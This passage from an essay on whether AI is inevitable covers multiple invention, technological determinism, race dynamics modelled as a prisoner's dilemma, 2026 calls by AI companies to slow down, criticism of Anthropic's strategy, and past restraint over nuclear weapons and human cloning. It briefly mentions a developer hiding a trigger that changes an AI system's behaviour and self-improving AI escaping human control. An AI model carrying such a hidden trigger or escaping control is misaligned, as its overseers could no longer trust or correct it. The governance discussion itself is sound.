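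He counted three kinds of multiple invention. In the weakest, someone had described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld, for example, patented a transistor in 1926 but probably never built it, and almost certainly couldn't have with the materials of the time. In the second, several people seriously tried to make a workable principle succeed, as others did with ammonia synthesis before Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch managed it. In the strongest, more than one person succeeded or came close.

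Potter found at least one of these for 105 of the 190 inventions, or 55%. For 72 of them, or 38%, more than one person succeeded or nearly succeeded. Seven men in four countries independently discovered stainless steel. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than thirty attempts to build a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, the year Cyrus McCormick first ran his in the United States. The rate was similar for chemical, mechanical, electrical and medical inventions, and did not clearly change between 1800 and 1970. Kelly, by contrast, reports Simonton's finding that duplicate discoveries have become more common over the centuries.

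These figures support Merton only in part. For 118 of the 190 inventions, Potter found no second success or near-success. Some of these may be cases where other people gave up after hearing of the first success, but we don't know how many.

In *How common is independent discovery?*, Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, found much lower rates. He begins with a 1966 survey of American academics, in which 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being beaten over a whole project would be about 2.5%. Similarly, a study of structural biology between 1999 and 2017 found that separate teams had unknowingly worked on the same thing for 2.9% of proteins. The study could identify these teams because biologists who work out the shape of a protein deposit it in a shared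 database, usually in confidence until they publish.

The rate is far lower in patents. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something rather than the first to apply. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding to decide between them. Clancy found 1,329 such decisions from 1998 to 2014. Even if all of them were cases of independent invention, they would make up only about 0.02% of the 6.3 million successful patent applications filed over a similar period.

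Scientists may have a different impression because they remember their careers rather than single projects. In the 1966 survey, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once. If the chance is 2.5% on each project, a scientist has about that same chance, 63%, of being beaten at least once in 40 projects.

### From a yearly rate to twenty years

Clancy estimated the chance that someone else would eventually have the same idea if its first discoverer dropped it. He assumed that an idea takes a year to publish, and that there is a 2 to 3% chance that somebody else publishes it during that year. If the first researcher gives up and this chance stays the same every year, the chance that nobody has published the idea after 20 years is between 54% (0.97^20) and 67% (0.98^20). If the project takes two years instead of one, so that the 2 to 3% chance covers two years, the range rises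 to 74 to 82%.

On these figures, most ideas would still be missing two decades after their discoverer gave up. But the chance that someone else will have found an idea keeps growing with time, as it does under a ban that lowers a technology's annual chance of being developed without removing it. At 3% a year, the chance passes one half after 23 years, and at 2% after 35.

Clancy gives two reasons not to trust the calculation too far. First, the yearly chance that someone finds an idea may rise as scientists learn more about the surrounding subject, or fall as they move on to other things. Second, some ideas attract many more people than others. In the protein database, the most popular group of related structures had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Papers on proteins that more than one team had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the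 rest. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being found each year instead of 2 or 3%, the chance that nobody finds it within 20 years is 12%.

This explains much of the gap between the two sets of results. Potter's list contains only inventions that historians consider important, and more people work on important problems. Clancy's figures cover ordinary papers and patents, most of which matter to few people.

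The researchers also mean different things by "the same invention". Potter counts two steam turbines of different types as one invention made twice, while a patent covers precise claims that a rival can often avoid with a small change. Any two bulbs that glow are the same invention if we define it as "electric light", but hardly any are if we specify the filament and the vacuum.

The two estimates also cover different lengths of time. Clancy's 2 to 3% is the chance that somebody reaches the same result during the project, while Potter's multiple inventions can be decades apart. Lilienfeld, for example, patented his transistor 22 years before Bell Labs applied for its own patent. A chance of 2 to 3% a year adds up to between 33% and 46% over twenty years, a range that includes Potter's 38% for successes and near-successes. This agreement may be partly a coincidence, but it shows that the two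 results are closer than they look.

Independence is the hardest thing to check. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, which makes it stronger and more elastic, but Hancock apparently began only after examining a sample of Goodyear's rubber. Potter excluded cases like this, but he generally accepted historians' judgements that two inventors had worked independently, so his total may include some undetected copying. Similarly, several companies now make good chatbots, but most use a design called the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. The success of these chatbots is therefore poor evidence that somebody else would have invented the transformer.

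Clancy thinks the most fragile ideas are those whose importance nobody sees in advance, because few people look for them. Potter replies that his list includes such inventions and still has a high rate of multiples. He admits this is weak evidence, since he did not separate these inventions from the ones everyone wanted.

### What happens when scientists lose touch

If discoveries depended only on the state of knowledge, two groups of scientists who started with the same knowledge and then lost contact should keep making the same discoveries. Clancy describes two cases where researchers can check this.

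The First World War divided science into two camps. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides. Before 1914, a paper from one side was about as similar to the closest papers from the other side as to papers from its own country. During the war, the two sides' papers grew less alike every year. After the war, the gap stopped growing but did not fully close.

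Soviet and American mathematicians worked apart for much longer. In Moscow, Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold developed subjects that few Americans worked on. When contact resumed around 1990, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and found that Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on such problems. American mathematicians also began to cite Soviet papers much more often.

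These cases are good evidence that isolated researchers choose different questions, but weaker evidence that one side misses the most important answers. Papers with different titles can still lead to the same major discoveries over time, and the war lasted only four years. George Borjas and Kirk Doran, who studied the mathematicians, found that the arrival of Soviet work barely changed the total number of American papers and citations. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the Iron Curtain anyway, or that Americans may have found them independently.

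The nuclear physicists were also isolated from one another, yet six teams found the same formula. All six were trying to make a chain reaction work, whereas the mathematicians in Moscow and at Harvard could choose their own problems. Convergence seems to be strongest when many people want the same result and can recognise it.

### Societies that took another path

Matthijs Maas, who writes about AI governance and the history of technology, thinks many people ignore most of the societies that ever existed and so underestimate how much technological paths can differ. Maas's *No True Scotland* gives the example of Cahokia, a large and complex society near modern St Louis that had no writing. Maas examines five ways a determinist could distinguish real technological civilisations from places like Cahokia, and rejects them all.

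One is to count only societies with the familiar marks of civilisation, such as stone monuments, roads and a standing army. Maas objects that this makes the argument circular, because societies chosen for having certain technologies will naturally have them in common. The list of things the Aztecs and the Spanish shared partly has this problem, since several items on it, such as monumental buildings and armies, are among the usual reasons for calling a society a civilisation.

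People who judge a society only by the art and monuments that survive will underestimate societies that built in wood. In the second century the Kushan rulers built a wooden tower at least 400 feet tall near modern Peshawar, but lightning burned it down.

Maas also rejects counting only societies that treated their people well, because oppressive societies invented things too. He doesn't accept survival against rivals as a test either, because societies with less advanced technology sometimes defeated or outlasted empires.

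Maas's most serious opponents count only the technologies that led to the Industrial Revolution. He replies that historians still disagree about what caused it. Mining matters most if the cause was cheap coal, and the printing press matters most if it was the exchange of ideas. Until historians agree, nobody can say which earlier technologies led to the Industrial Revolution and which were dead ends.

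He concludes that historians should include premodern cases and weigh each on its merits. He accepts that recent societies can teach us more about modern technology because they resemble ours more closely. This leaves determinists a reasonable argument. The economist Robert Heilbroner, whom Maas quotes, thought that technical change follows a more regular path under capitalism than it did in ancient China or Rome, because economic pressure guides it. If he was right, the variety of premodern societies shows that humanity had several paths open to it, but is weaker evidence of how many a competitive modern economy leaves open.

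### Major technologies and their details

Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, weighs the evidence on both sides and thinks path dependence is probably strong. Inventors combine existing components, and 100 components can form 4,950 pairs and more than 75 million sets of five, so inventors will have tried only a small fraction of the possible combinations. Some of the inventions they find get an early lead, often by luck, and then keep it.

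On the other hand, only a small fraction of these combinations may be useful. Researchers can discover the same regularity in nature by different routes, and human inventors, unlike biological evolution, can look ahead. Clancy concludes that policy can greatly change the timing, order and form of new technologies, but that the major kinds of technology "will tend to show up eventually, in one way or another".

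Clancy's view seems to fit the evidence best, though some parts of it are better supported than others. Multiple invention makes it likely that an important technology many people are trying to build will still be built if any one of them is lost. It gives much less support to the claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, because Clancy expects the order to vary. It also doesn't show what would happen if everyone who could build a technology agreed not to, since in all these cases other people were free to carry on.

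### Invented twice and seldom used

Even if several people had independently made every invention, that would not determine what people do with an invention once they have it. Konrad Zuse built a working programmable computer in Germany in 1941, independently of the Americans and the British, but hardly anyone in those countries noticed for decades. In Hillis's picture of the ten thousand people with the same idea, the last step is getting the world to adopt it.

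Supersonic airliners are a clearer case. The Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 first flew on the last day of 1968, and the British and French Concorde followed about two months later. The two teams were not fully independent, because Soviet spies had obtained some of Concorde's plans, but all three governments had decided to build a supersonic airliner and had engineers who could do it. The Tu-144 made only 55 scheduled passenger flights before the Soviet airline Aeroflot withdrew it in 1978. Concorde flew until 2003, and no airline has operated a supersonic passenger service since.

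## The argument that someone else will build it

Multiple invention is evidence that when one person fails to make something, another often can. It doesn't explain why the other person would bother, and people who call AI inevitable usually explain that by competition, as Vinge did in 1993. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

- The technology is feasible.
- Whoever has it gains a large advantage, and gains it quickly.
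- Several firms or states are able to build it.
- They cannot bind one another to hold back.
- So somebody will build it.

If the premises are true, everyone who can build the technology has a strong motive to do so. Somebody probably will, but this isn't certain, because people sometimes ignore strong motives. The conclusion is also a case of conditional inevitability, so anyone who can make one of the premises false may be able to prevent the technology. The feasibility premise is settled for AI that does some office work, because companies already sell it, but it is still a prediction for superintelligence. Most of the dispute is about the other three premises.

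### Competition as the mechanism

The political scientist Allan Dafoe studied technological determinism before he joined Google DeepMind to work on the governance of advanced AI. When he published *On Technological Determinism* in 2015, most scholars used the term only to dismiss other people's views. Many were social constructivists, who study how particular people shaped a machine such as the bicycle, and who find choices and dead ends throughout its history. Dafoe accepted that such choices were real, but he also wanted to explain long trends, such as Moore's law, that seem to continue regardless of anyone's choices.

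Dafoe called his explanation "military–economic adaptationism". Each group can choose whether and how to use a new technology, but if one uses it to become richer or stronger in war, its rivals come under pressure to do the same. Those that refuse gradually lose customers, land and people to groups that use it. Eventually, most of the surviving groups use the technology, including many that would rather not. In a February 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he agreed with an old saying that technology merely opens a door, but added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

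Governments and firms imagine what would happen if they fell behind, and adapt before it happens. This makes the theory harder to test, because a company that adopts AI out of fear of its rivals looks much like one that adopts it because AI is fashionable. Dafoe acknowledges that a critic can say an ideology of capitalism or military greatness drives people, not competition itself.

Dafoe's main example is Japan, because the pressure there was unusually easy to see. In the seventeenth century the shogun's government brought the country's gunsmiths under central control and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe overstates the result when he says the Japanese forgot the technology, since some gunsmiths kept working and local lords kept stocks of old guns. But Japan did fall far behind. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships to demand trade, and said he would return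 with more of them. Within fifteen years the shogun's government had fallen, and its successors set out to learn Western industry and weaponry as fast as they could.

Japan, protected by the sea, refused guns for about two centuries, until foreigners with better weapons arrived. The case shows how one society's refusal can end, but not what would happen if all the rivals refused together, because European and American gunmakers never stopped.

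Another of Dafoe's examples, taken from the historian Thomas Hughes, is weaker. Small local systems supplied Britain's electricity, which suited British ideas of local democracy, and Dafoe says they lasted until the Second World War made them too expensive. But in 1926 Parliament created a board to build a national grid, and most of the grid was working by the mid-1930s. The high cost of local supply was enough to end it before the war.

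### Large scales and small ones

Dafoe's theory also suggests why scholars disagree about determinism. Those who study a few people over a few years tend to conclude that choices matter, while those who study whole societies over centuries tend to find that they matter much less. Dafoe thinks both can be right at their own scale. He imagines some scientists explaining waves by the wind, others by thrown stones, and a third group noticing that water levels around the world follow the Moon. The third group can't say how the Moon could move water, but the others would be wrong to dismiss them for that.

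On this view, a claim about AI is easier to defend when it covers more actors and a longer period. The theory supports "Some country will have AGI by 2100" far better than "This company will have AGI by 2029." The first claim covers the whole world and most of a century, which leaves time for those who refuse to build AGI to lose out to competitors. The second depends on a few hundred people's decisions, the company's funding and luck.

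Even on the largest scale, the mechanism depends on competition between groups. A group that refuses a technology loses resources to groups that accept it, but if every group refuses, none loses resources this way. Dafoe doesn't treat joint action as hopeless. He told 80,000 Hours that military competition had declined a lot in the modern era, though governments still act out of fear of falling behind an adversary. He described global coordination as almost a necessary and sufficient condition for AI to go well. He argued that if people could coordinate globally, they could use AI only as far as was safe, even if researchers had only partly solved the problem of making it behave as intended.

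### An advantage too large to refuse

Barnett and colleagues think that coordination among countries to restrain AI will not hold. They accept that countries have restrained nuclear power and human cloning, but say that nuclear power had good substitutes and that cloning would take decades or centuries to bring benefits. They limit their claim to technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", as nuclear weapons did. They include AI because they think a machine could in principle do any task, so a nation that refused AI would quickly fall far behind.

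In *Technocalvinism*, the start-up founder Luke Drago objects that nobody could ever refute this claim. If a technology arrives early, the claim's defenders can say its advantage was decisive, and if nobody develops it, they can say it wasn't. To test the claim, forecasters would have to rate each technology's advantage before they knew what happened to it. They would also have to allow for governments changing that advantage. Drago gives the example of renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years until it could compete with fossil fuels.

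AI would probably get a high rating. Long before anyone could build a machine able to do most jobs, it was reasonable to expect that it would make its owners rich. But having a technology is different from having it first. At most, Barnett and colleagues show that refusing AI for good would be very costly. Their argument gives much less reason to think that waiting a year would be. If a rival can match a new model within months, the first company gets only a few months of extra profit, unless it can use its lead to get further ahead. It could do that through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems. Whether this would turn a small lead into a large one is probably the most important open question about how hard the race is to slow.

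### Two rivals and an inspector

The claim that rivals can't bind one another is easier to examine with numbers. Suppose A and B each decide whether to build without knowing what the other will do. In the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by building. If B builds, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by building. Building is one point better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both build and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if neither built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to hold back don't help, because each side gains by breaking its promise.

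Now suppose that an inspector detects anyone who builds alone, and a penalty lowers the lone builder's payoff from 4 to 2. If A expects B to hold back, A should now hold back too, because 3 is more than 2. If A expects B to build, A should still build, because 2 is more than 1. Both sides holding back and both sides building are now stable outcomes, because neither side can gain by changing its decision alone. With these payoffs, each side should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

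Inspectors won't catch every lone builder. If they catch 80%, the average penalty is 1.6, and A should hold back only if it is more than 62.5% sure that B will too. If they catch fewer than half, A should build however much it trusts B. The size of the prize also matters, since a penalty of 2 would not deter A if building alone were worth 10.

A government can do more with firms in its own country, because it can penalise every firm that builds, even if they all do. With the penalty, a firm that builds gets 2 if its rival holds back and 0 if its rival builds, while a firm that holds back gets 3 and 1 respectively. Each firm therefore does better by holding back whatever its rival does, so it doesn't need to trust the rival. No government has authority over both the United States and China, so any penalties would have to come from the two states themselves.

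Danger to the builder can deter building, just as a penalty can. Suppose building might cause a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. If that risk is above 25%, the lone builder's average payoff drops below 3, and holding back becomes the best response to a rival that holds back, even without an inspector. But if B is going to build anyway, A faces the risk whether or not it builds, so it should still build unless its own work adds much to the risk. Two people who both believe that AI is dangerous can therefore end up racing if neither trusts the other.

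Restraint is also easier to sustain when the choice repeats. Suppose A and B face the original choice repeatedly, and each responds to the other's building by building from then on. Both do at least as well by holding back, provided that after each round there is at least an even chance of another. But retaliation is impossible if the first builder gains a lead that nobody can ever close, so restraint is easier to enforce when progress is gradual than when it comes in a sudden leap.

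### What the companies did in 2026

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies publicly said they wanted to slow down. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Two days later, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of some of the other largest AI companies had joined the call. They included Altman and Elon Musk, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

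Their support is weaker evidence than it may seem. Both sides in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer that everyone held back, so both would welcome a call for restraint and then build. A better test is whether the companies will accept inspections and penalties. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the principles for legislation that Amodei proposed in a second essay on the subject. One would place evaluators inside companies with the same kind of access as employees, which would raise the chance of catching a company that broke the rules. Another would set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

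Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race. A slowdown that fixed every company's position would suit the leader best, which gives the others a reason to cheat. Competition law also often forbids rivals to agree privately on what they will bring to market. Both problems are reasons for governments to set the rules, and Karpf thinks regulation can change which uses of a technology are profitable.

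### Ten builders or one decision

The chance that someone builds a technology can accumulate across builders, just as it can accumulate across years of delay. Suppose ten companies can build a technology, and each has a 20% chance of deciding to. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If all ten always make the same decision, the chance is 20%.

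| How the ten companies decide | Chance that somebody builds |
|---|---|
| Each independently | 89% |
| In five pairs, each pair deciding together | 67% |
| In three blocs, each bloc deciding together | 49% |
| All alike | 20% |

Each company is equally likely to build in every row. The rows differ in how much the companies' decisions have in common, which "if we don't, somebody else will" leaves out. Companies decide alike when they are subject to the same law, buy from the same supplier or read the same evidence of danger. They also watch one another. The quick responses to Amodei's essay suggest that a public move by one leader can influence the rest, at least in what they say. But a company that withdraws leaves its customers to its rivals, who may then have more reason to build.

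These sums also explain why the argument convinces people inside companies. If ten independent companies each have a 20% chance of building it and one withdraws, the chance that at least one builds it falls only from 89% to 87%. Every company can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would barely matter. But if something reduced each company's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one builds it would fall to 40%.

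In late 2026, fewer than ten companies are at the very front. Karpf describes "a handful" in an outright race, and three of them make the strongest public models: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Others are close behind, including Chinese companies that publish open-weight models.

A pause by the three leading companies alone would not keep today's level of AI out of other hands for long, but it might delay more advanced AI for much longer. Followers learn from the leaders' published methods and can train on the answers of the leaders' models. They would lose this help once they caught up, so today's gap, measured while the leaders are still advancing, doesn't show how quickly followers would go beyond the point where the leaders stopped.

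Chip supply is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI, and Google and Amazon design their own, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the chips for all three. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines TSMC needs to print the finest patterns. Three companies, two in South Korea and one in the United States, make nearly all the special memory these chips use. A few governments could therefore restrict the supply if they agreed to, and a data centre full of such chips is hard to hide. China is the main exception, because it is building its own supply chain, though so far with older machines.

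Skilled people were scarce too. Drago pointed out in his reply to Mechanize that Meta had reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars, and raised the offer by about half when the researcher refused. This scarcity gives researchers some power over what companies build, but they will have less if AI systems take over more of the research.

The concentration of AI development in a few companies and suppliers may not last. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that AI breakthroughs have a natural window, which opens when computing becomes cheap enough. Researchers knew the main ideas behind neural networks long before they could afford the computing to use them. Once any doctoral student could afford to experiment, somebody was almost bound to discover how useful the ideas were. If Dafoe is right, falling costs will keep increasing the number of people able to build a given kind of AI, and with it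 the chance each year that someone does. Restraint would be easiest to organise while a few companies and suppliers can still stop the technology from being built.

### "It may as well be us"

People also use the argument to justify building AI themselves. If AI is coming anyway, they say, it is better that careful people build it. Anthropic makes the best-known version of this argument. In an early account of its views, the company said its founders started it because they thought AI's impact might match that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and were not confident that it would go well. According to Business Today (2026), Anthropic now reasons that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it, so safety-focused developers should stay at the frontier instead of leaving it to less cautious rivals. *Claude's Constitution*, the Anthropic document that contains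 this reasoning, states the premise as a condition: "If powerful AI is coming regardless".

Amodei adds that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits, or would leave it to authoritarian powers. He says Anthropic has tried to start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. A person who looks only at results would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this ignored something important, because George would have to spend his life on work he thinks is wrong.

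Even for those who look only at results, the comparison helps Anthropic less than it seems to. The laboratory has one opening, so George would take another chemist's place, but a new AI company adds a competitor. OpenAI carried on after Anthropic's founders left, so the race gained a company. In a 2013 model of such a race, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that extra teams can increase the danger, because each team has more reason to skimp on safety to win. To justify itself on results, a careful company has to reduce the danger by more than its presence in the race increases it.

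The evidence on that is mixed. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) says that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that its commercial success gives it influence over policy, but still thinks its strategy is deeply flawed. According to CA23, Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can still control, then pause and use its lead for safety research, but it is unlikely to have a lead of even one month. If so, the competition that supposedly makes AI inevitable would leave Anthropic very little time for that research.

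On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, the Center for AI Safety and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges, and of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), calls the signatories a rare coalition. They include Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development, and several leaders of groups that campaign for a pause. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week and reported that the offering had raised more than $81 billion.

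The statement doesn't answer the claim that others would build the technology if Anthropic stopped, and the introduction printed above it accepts that Anthropic's rivals are racing too. But the case for staying at the frontier depends on Anthropic being safer than those rivals, and the signatories deny that it is safe. This weakens the case without refuting it, because someone could agree that Anthropic isn't safe enough and still think it safer than its rivals.

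Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the signatories, made a different objection the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He admits that he doesn't know whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone if you can do it more safely than the competition. But he thinks that anyone who does so because they can't stop the race has an even greater duty to do everything they can to change the circumstances. This objection holds even if the race is real. A company that cites competition as its reason should welcome anything that would reduce the competition, so its support for enforceable limits on everyone, itself included, is a fair test of its sincerity. Amodei's recent essays count in Anthropic's favour here, though making proposals is easier than obeying a limit.

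### Hastening what is coming

Even if nothing could prevent AGI, those who build it would still be responsible for when it arrives and in what form. Killing someone is still murder even though the victim would have died eventually. If a company's work brings AGI forward by a year, the company is responsible for patients getting new treatments a year sooner and for everyone having a year less to prepare.

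Barnett and colleagues partly accept this, since they argue that people should speed AI up. They expect automation to bring great wealth and medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, so they think every year of delay would be a great loss. That argument depends on the benefits, and calling AI inevitable doesn't make it stronger. Drago calls the inevitability position "technocalvinism", after the doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. He thinks people use inevitability to avoid blame for speeding up harmful technologies.

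*Water Above the Ocean* is a more sympathetic critique. It says that the way a society produces its goods largely determines what kind of society it becomes, and it wants some kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, to spread faster. But in reply to the image of a stream in a valley, it points out that some water stays frozen in glaciers for over a million years, and it argues that the route matters as well as the destination. It says Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while hundreds of thousands of people died when India became independent. Speeding up AI leaves societies less time to adapt and increases every risk of the transition. The paper says that speeding up may still be worthwhile, but that people who think so should stop pretending to be "innocent agents of gravity" and make the case for it.

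### Learning to act together

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply to the Mechanize essay that it leaves out the possibility of people getting better at coordinating. He agrees that humanity is not very coordinated now, but he thinks the long-term trend is towards a civilisation that acts more deliberately and could choose its path through the available technologies. He describes the present as a race between people who are building tools for coordination and people who are trying to make human labour worthless.

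This directly challenges the premise that rivals can't bind one another, which is true now but may not stay true. Kulveit gives little evidence for the trend, and it could reverse. Still, the two-player example shows that a modest change could be enough. When inspectors catch 40% of lone builders, holding back is never the best choice. If they caught 80%, it would be the best choice for anyone reasonably confident that the other side would hold back too.

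AI may help people reach agreements. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe described how two rivals might let their AI representatives negotiate inside a sealed system that releases only a proposed deal, or the news that there is none. People often bargain badly because they are afraid to reveal what they would accept, and the sealed system would remove that fear. He also mentioned the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that reads a group's opinions on a political question and drafts a statement the group can support. The researchers found that its drafts expressed a better consensus than those written by people hired for the same job.

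Dafoe doesn't assume that more capable AI will solve the problem on its own. AI systems may have more trouble understanding one another than people do, because their goals could be stranger and a developer could hide a trigger that completely changes a system's behaviour. A government would have good reason to distrust a rival's negotiating system. Dafoe wants researchers to work on cooperation early, just as engineers could usefully have invented the seat belt before the car.

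## Technologies that were held back

Governments, companies and scientists have sometimes chosen restraint, meaning they decided not to develop or use a technology that was feasible and offered some advantage. If competition is as powerful as the argument from it assumes, such cases should be rare. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the small research group AI Impacts, collects cases that pass a stricter test. Somebody must have expected to gain a lot from the technology and turned it down because it would harm other people. A company that drops a product because it would lose money does not count.

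Katja Grace argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that restraint is common and that the world "barely pursues any technologies". She listed valuable technologies that she guessed people had greatly slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, the genetic modification of people and a lot of medical research. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year. She also thinks economic incentives are weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though hundreds of thousands of Americans were dying of bacterial illnesses every year.

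Penicillin was neglected, though, and her list mixes technologies that people refused with others they just adopted slowly. To tell them apart, we have to look at what was possible in each case, who wanted the technology and what stopped them.

### Nine nuclear states instead of 25

On 21 March 1963 a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty to ban nuclear tests. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, answered that "unless we are successful" there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He said a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had the weapons, but today nine countries have them.

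Kennedy's forecast was conditional, so the low number doesn't prove him wrong. Other forecasters were less careful. *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an Asterisk article by Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear security, cites a survey of forecasts from 1949 to 1964, the great majority of which suggested that the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries was inevitable. Kennedy's figures came from a secret study that the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month earlier. It named eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973. China and Israel had it by then, India and South Africa built it later, and Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did.

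Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counted 31 countries that at least explored the possibility of a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen launched one, and ten of those acquired weapons they could deliver. So 14 of the 21 countries that drew back did so before launching a programme. Stopping early seems to have been easier than stopping later, although the countries that went ahead probably also wanted the bomb more. One of the ten that acquired weapons, South Africa, dismantled its six in 1989.

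Robichaud thinks most governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided they were better off without the bomb. Other countries worked hard to influence that decision. Gavin (2015) writes in *Strategies of Inhibition* that the United States went to "extraordinary lengths" to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons. It promised to defend allies that gave up nuclear ambitions, and the Soviet Union suppressed such ambitions among its own allies. From 1974, the countries that exported nuclear equipment agreed to sell certain items only under international inspection. The United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria.

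In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. The treaty was weak at first because France, China and several countries with active weapons programmes stayed out, and inspectors could visit only what a government declared. Governments strengthened the rules after India's nuclear test in 1974 and again after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991. The treaty now has 191 members. Robichaud thinks a shared belief that respectable countries don't acquire nuclear weapons may have mattered more than any single measure.

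The number of nuclear states has held steady, but the system that limits it is weakening. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February, and that in May the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members failed to agree on a closing document for the third review conference in a row. Great Decisions (2026), an American guide to foreign policy, describes the system as voluntary, with countries keeping to it because they feel safer that way. If enough of them stopped feeling safer, it could break down quickly.

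Barnett and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from nuclear weapons. They call these weapons the true test of whether people can control technology, because no conventional weapon is nearly as powerful, and they stress that many countries built and stockpiled them despite efforts to stop the spread. They are right that nobody prevented the bomb. The Soviet Union got it within four years of the United States, and SIPRI estimates that the world still has 12,187 warheads. But restraint has done much better at limiting how many countries have the bomb. If competition forced every capable state to build a weapon this powerful, Germany and Japan would have it.

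Defenders of the treaty consider how fast nuclear weapons spread as important as how many states have them, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2024). A slow spread gives governments time to build telephone hotlines and learn how their rivals behave in a crisis.

### Cloned monkeys but no cloned children

In February 1997 newspapers reported that scientists in Edinburgh had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. They had removed the DNA from an egg, fused the egg with a cell from the sheep they were copying, and applied a jolt of electricity. In principle the same steps could produce a child who is a genetic copy of a living person.

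Some people wanted to clone humans. *Human reproductive cloning* (Greely, 2020) describes the physicist Richard Seed, two fertility doctors who promised a clone within two years, and the Raëlians, a religious group that said aliens had told them to clone people. The Raëlians' company claimed 14 cloned babies by 2004 but let nobody test them, and hardly anyone believed it.

Early attempts to clone a human probably could not have succeeded, because human cloning was much harder than it looked. Researchers at an Oregon university used more than 15,000 monkey eggs trying to clone monkey embryos, and they first cloned human embryos in 2013. In 2018 a Chinese team announced the first cloned monkeys, two live births from about 80 cloned embryos and six pregnancies. Yet in 2020 Greely, a law professor at Stanford, wrote that he knew of nobody who had tried to produce a cloned child with the new methods,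 or had even announced a plan to.

The law explains only part of this. Dozens of countries ban reproductive cloning, but many never have. In February 2005, a United Nations committee narrowly approved a nonbinding declaration against it (McCook, *UN bans reproductive cloning*). Greely calls the lack of attempts "a real mystery". He notes that scientists found a simpler way to make a patient's own stem cells, which removed the main medical reason to clone embryos, and that gene editing may have drawn attention away from cloning. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui went to prison for editing the genes of three babies, which may have frightened others. Cloning still hasn't revived, and researchers said in Vilnius University's *Biotechnologist Dr Barasa* (2026) that scientists now discuss its medical uses more than copying people.

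Barnett and colleagues accept that cloning seems to be a genuine counterexample, but their reply that its benefits come too slowly is strong. A clone takes about twenty years to grow up and is then only a younger twin of somebody else. They also allow that about one human generation has passed since cloning became feasible. That is generous to their critics, because nobody had cloned a human embryo before 2013. With two live births from 80 embryos, anyone who tried would have been risking women's pregnancies and children's health.

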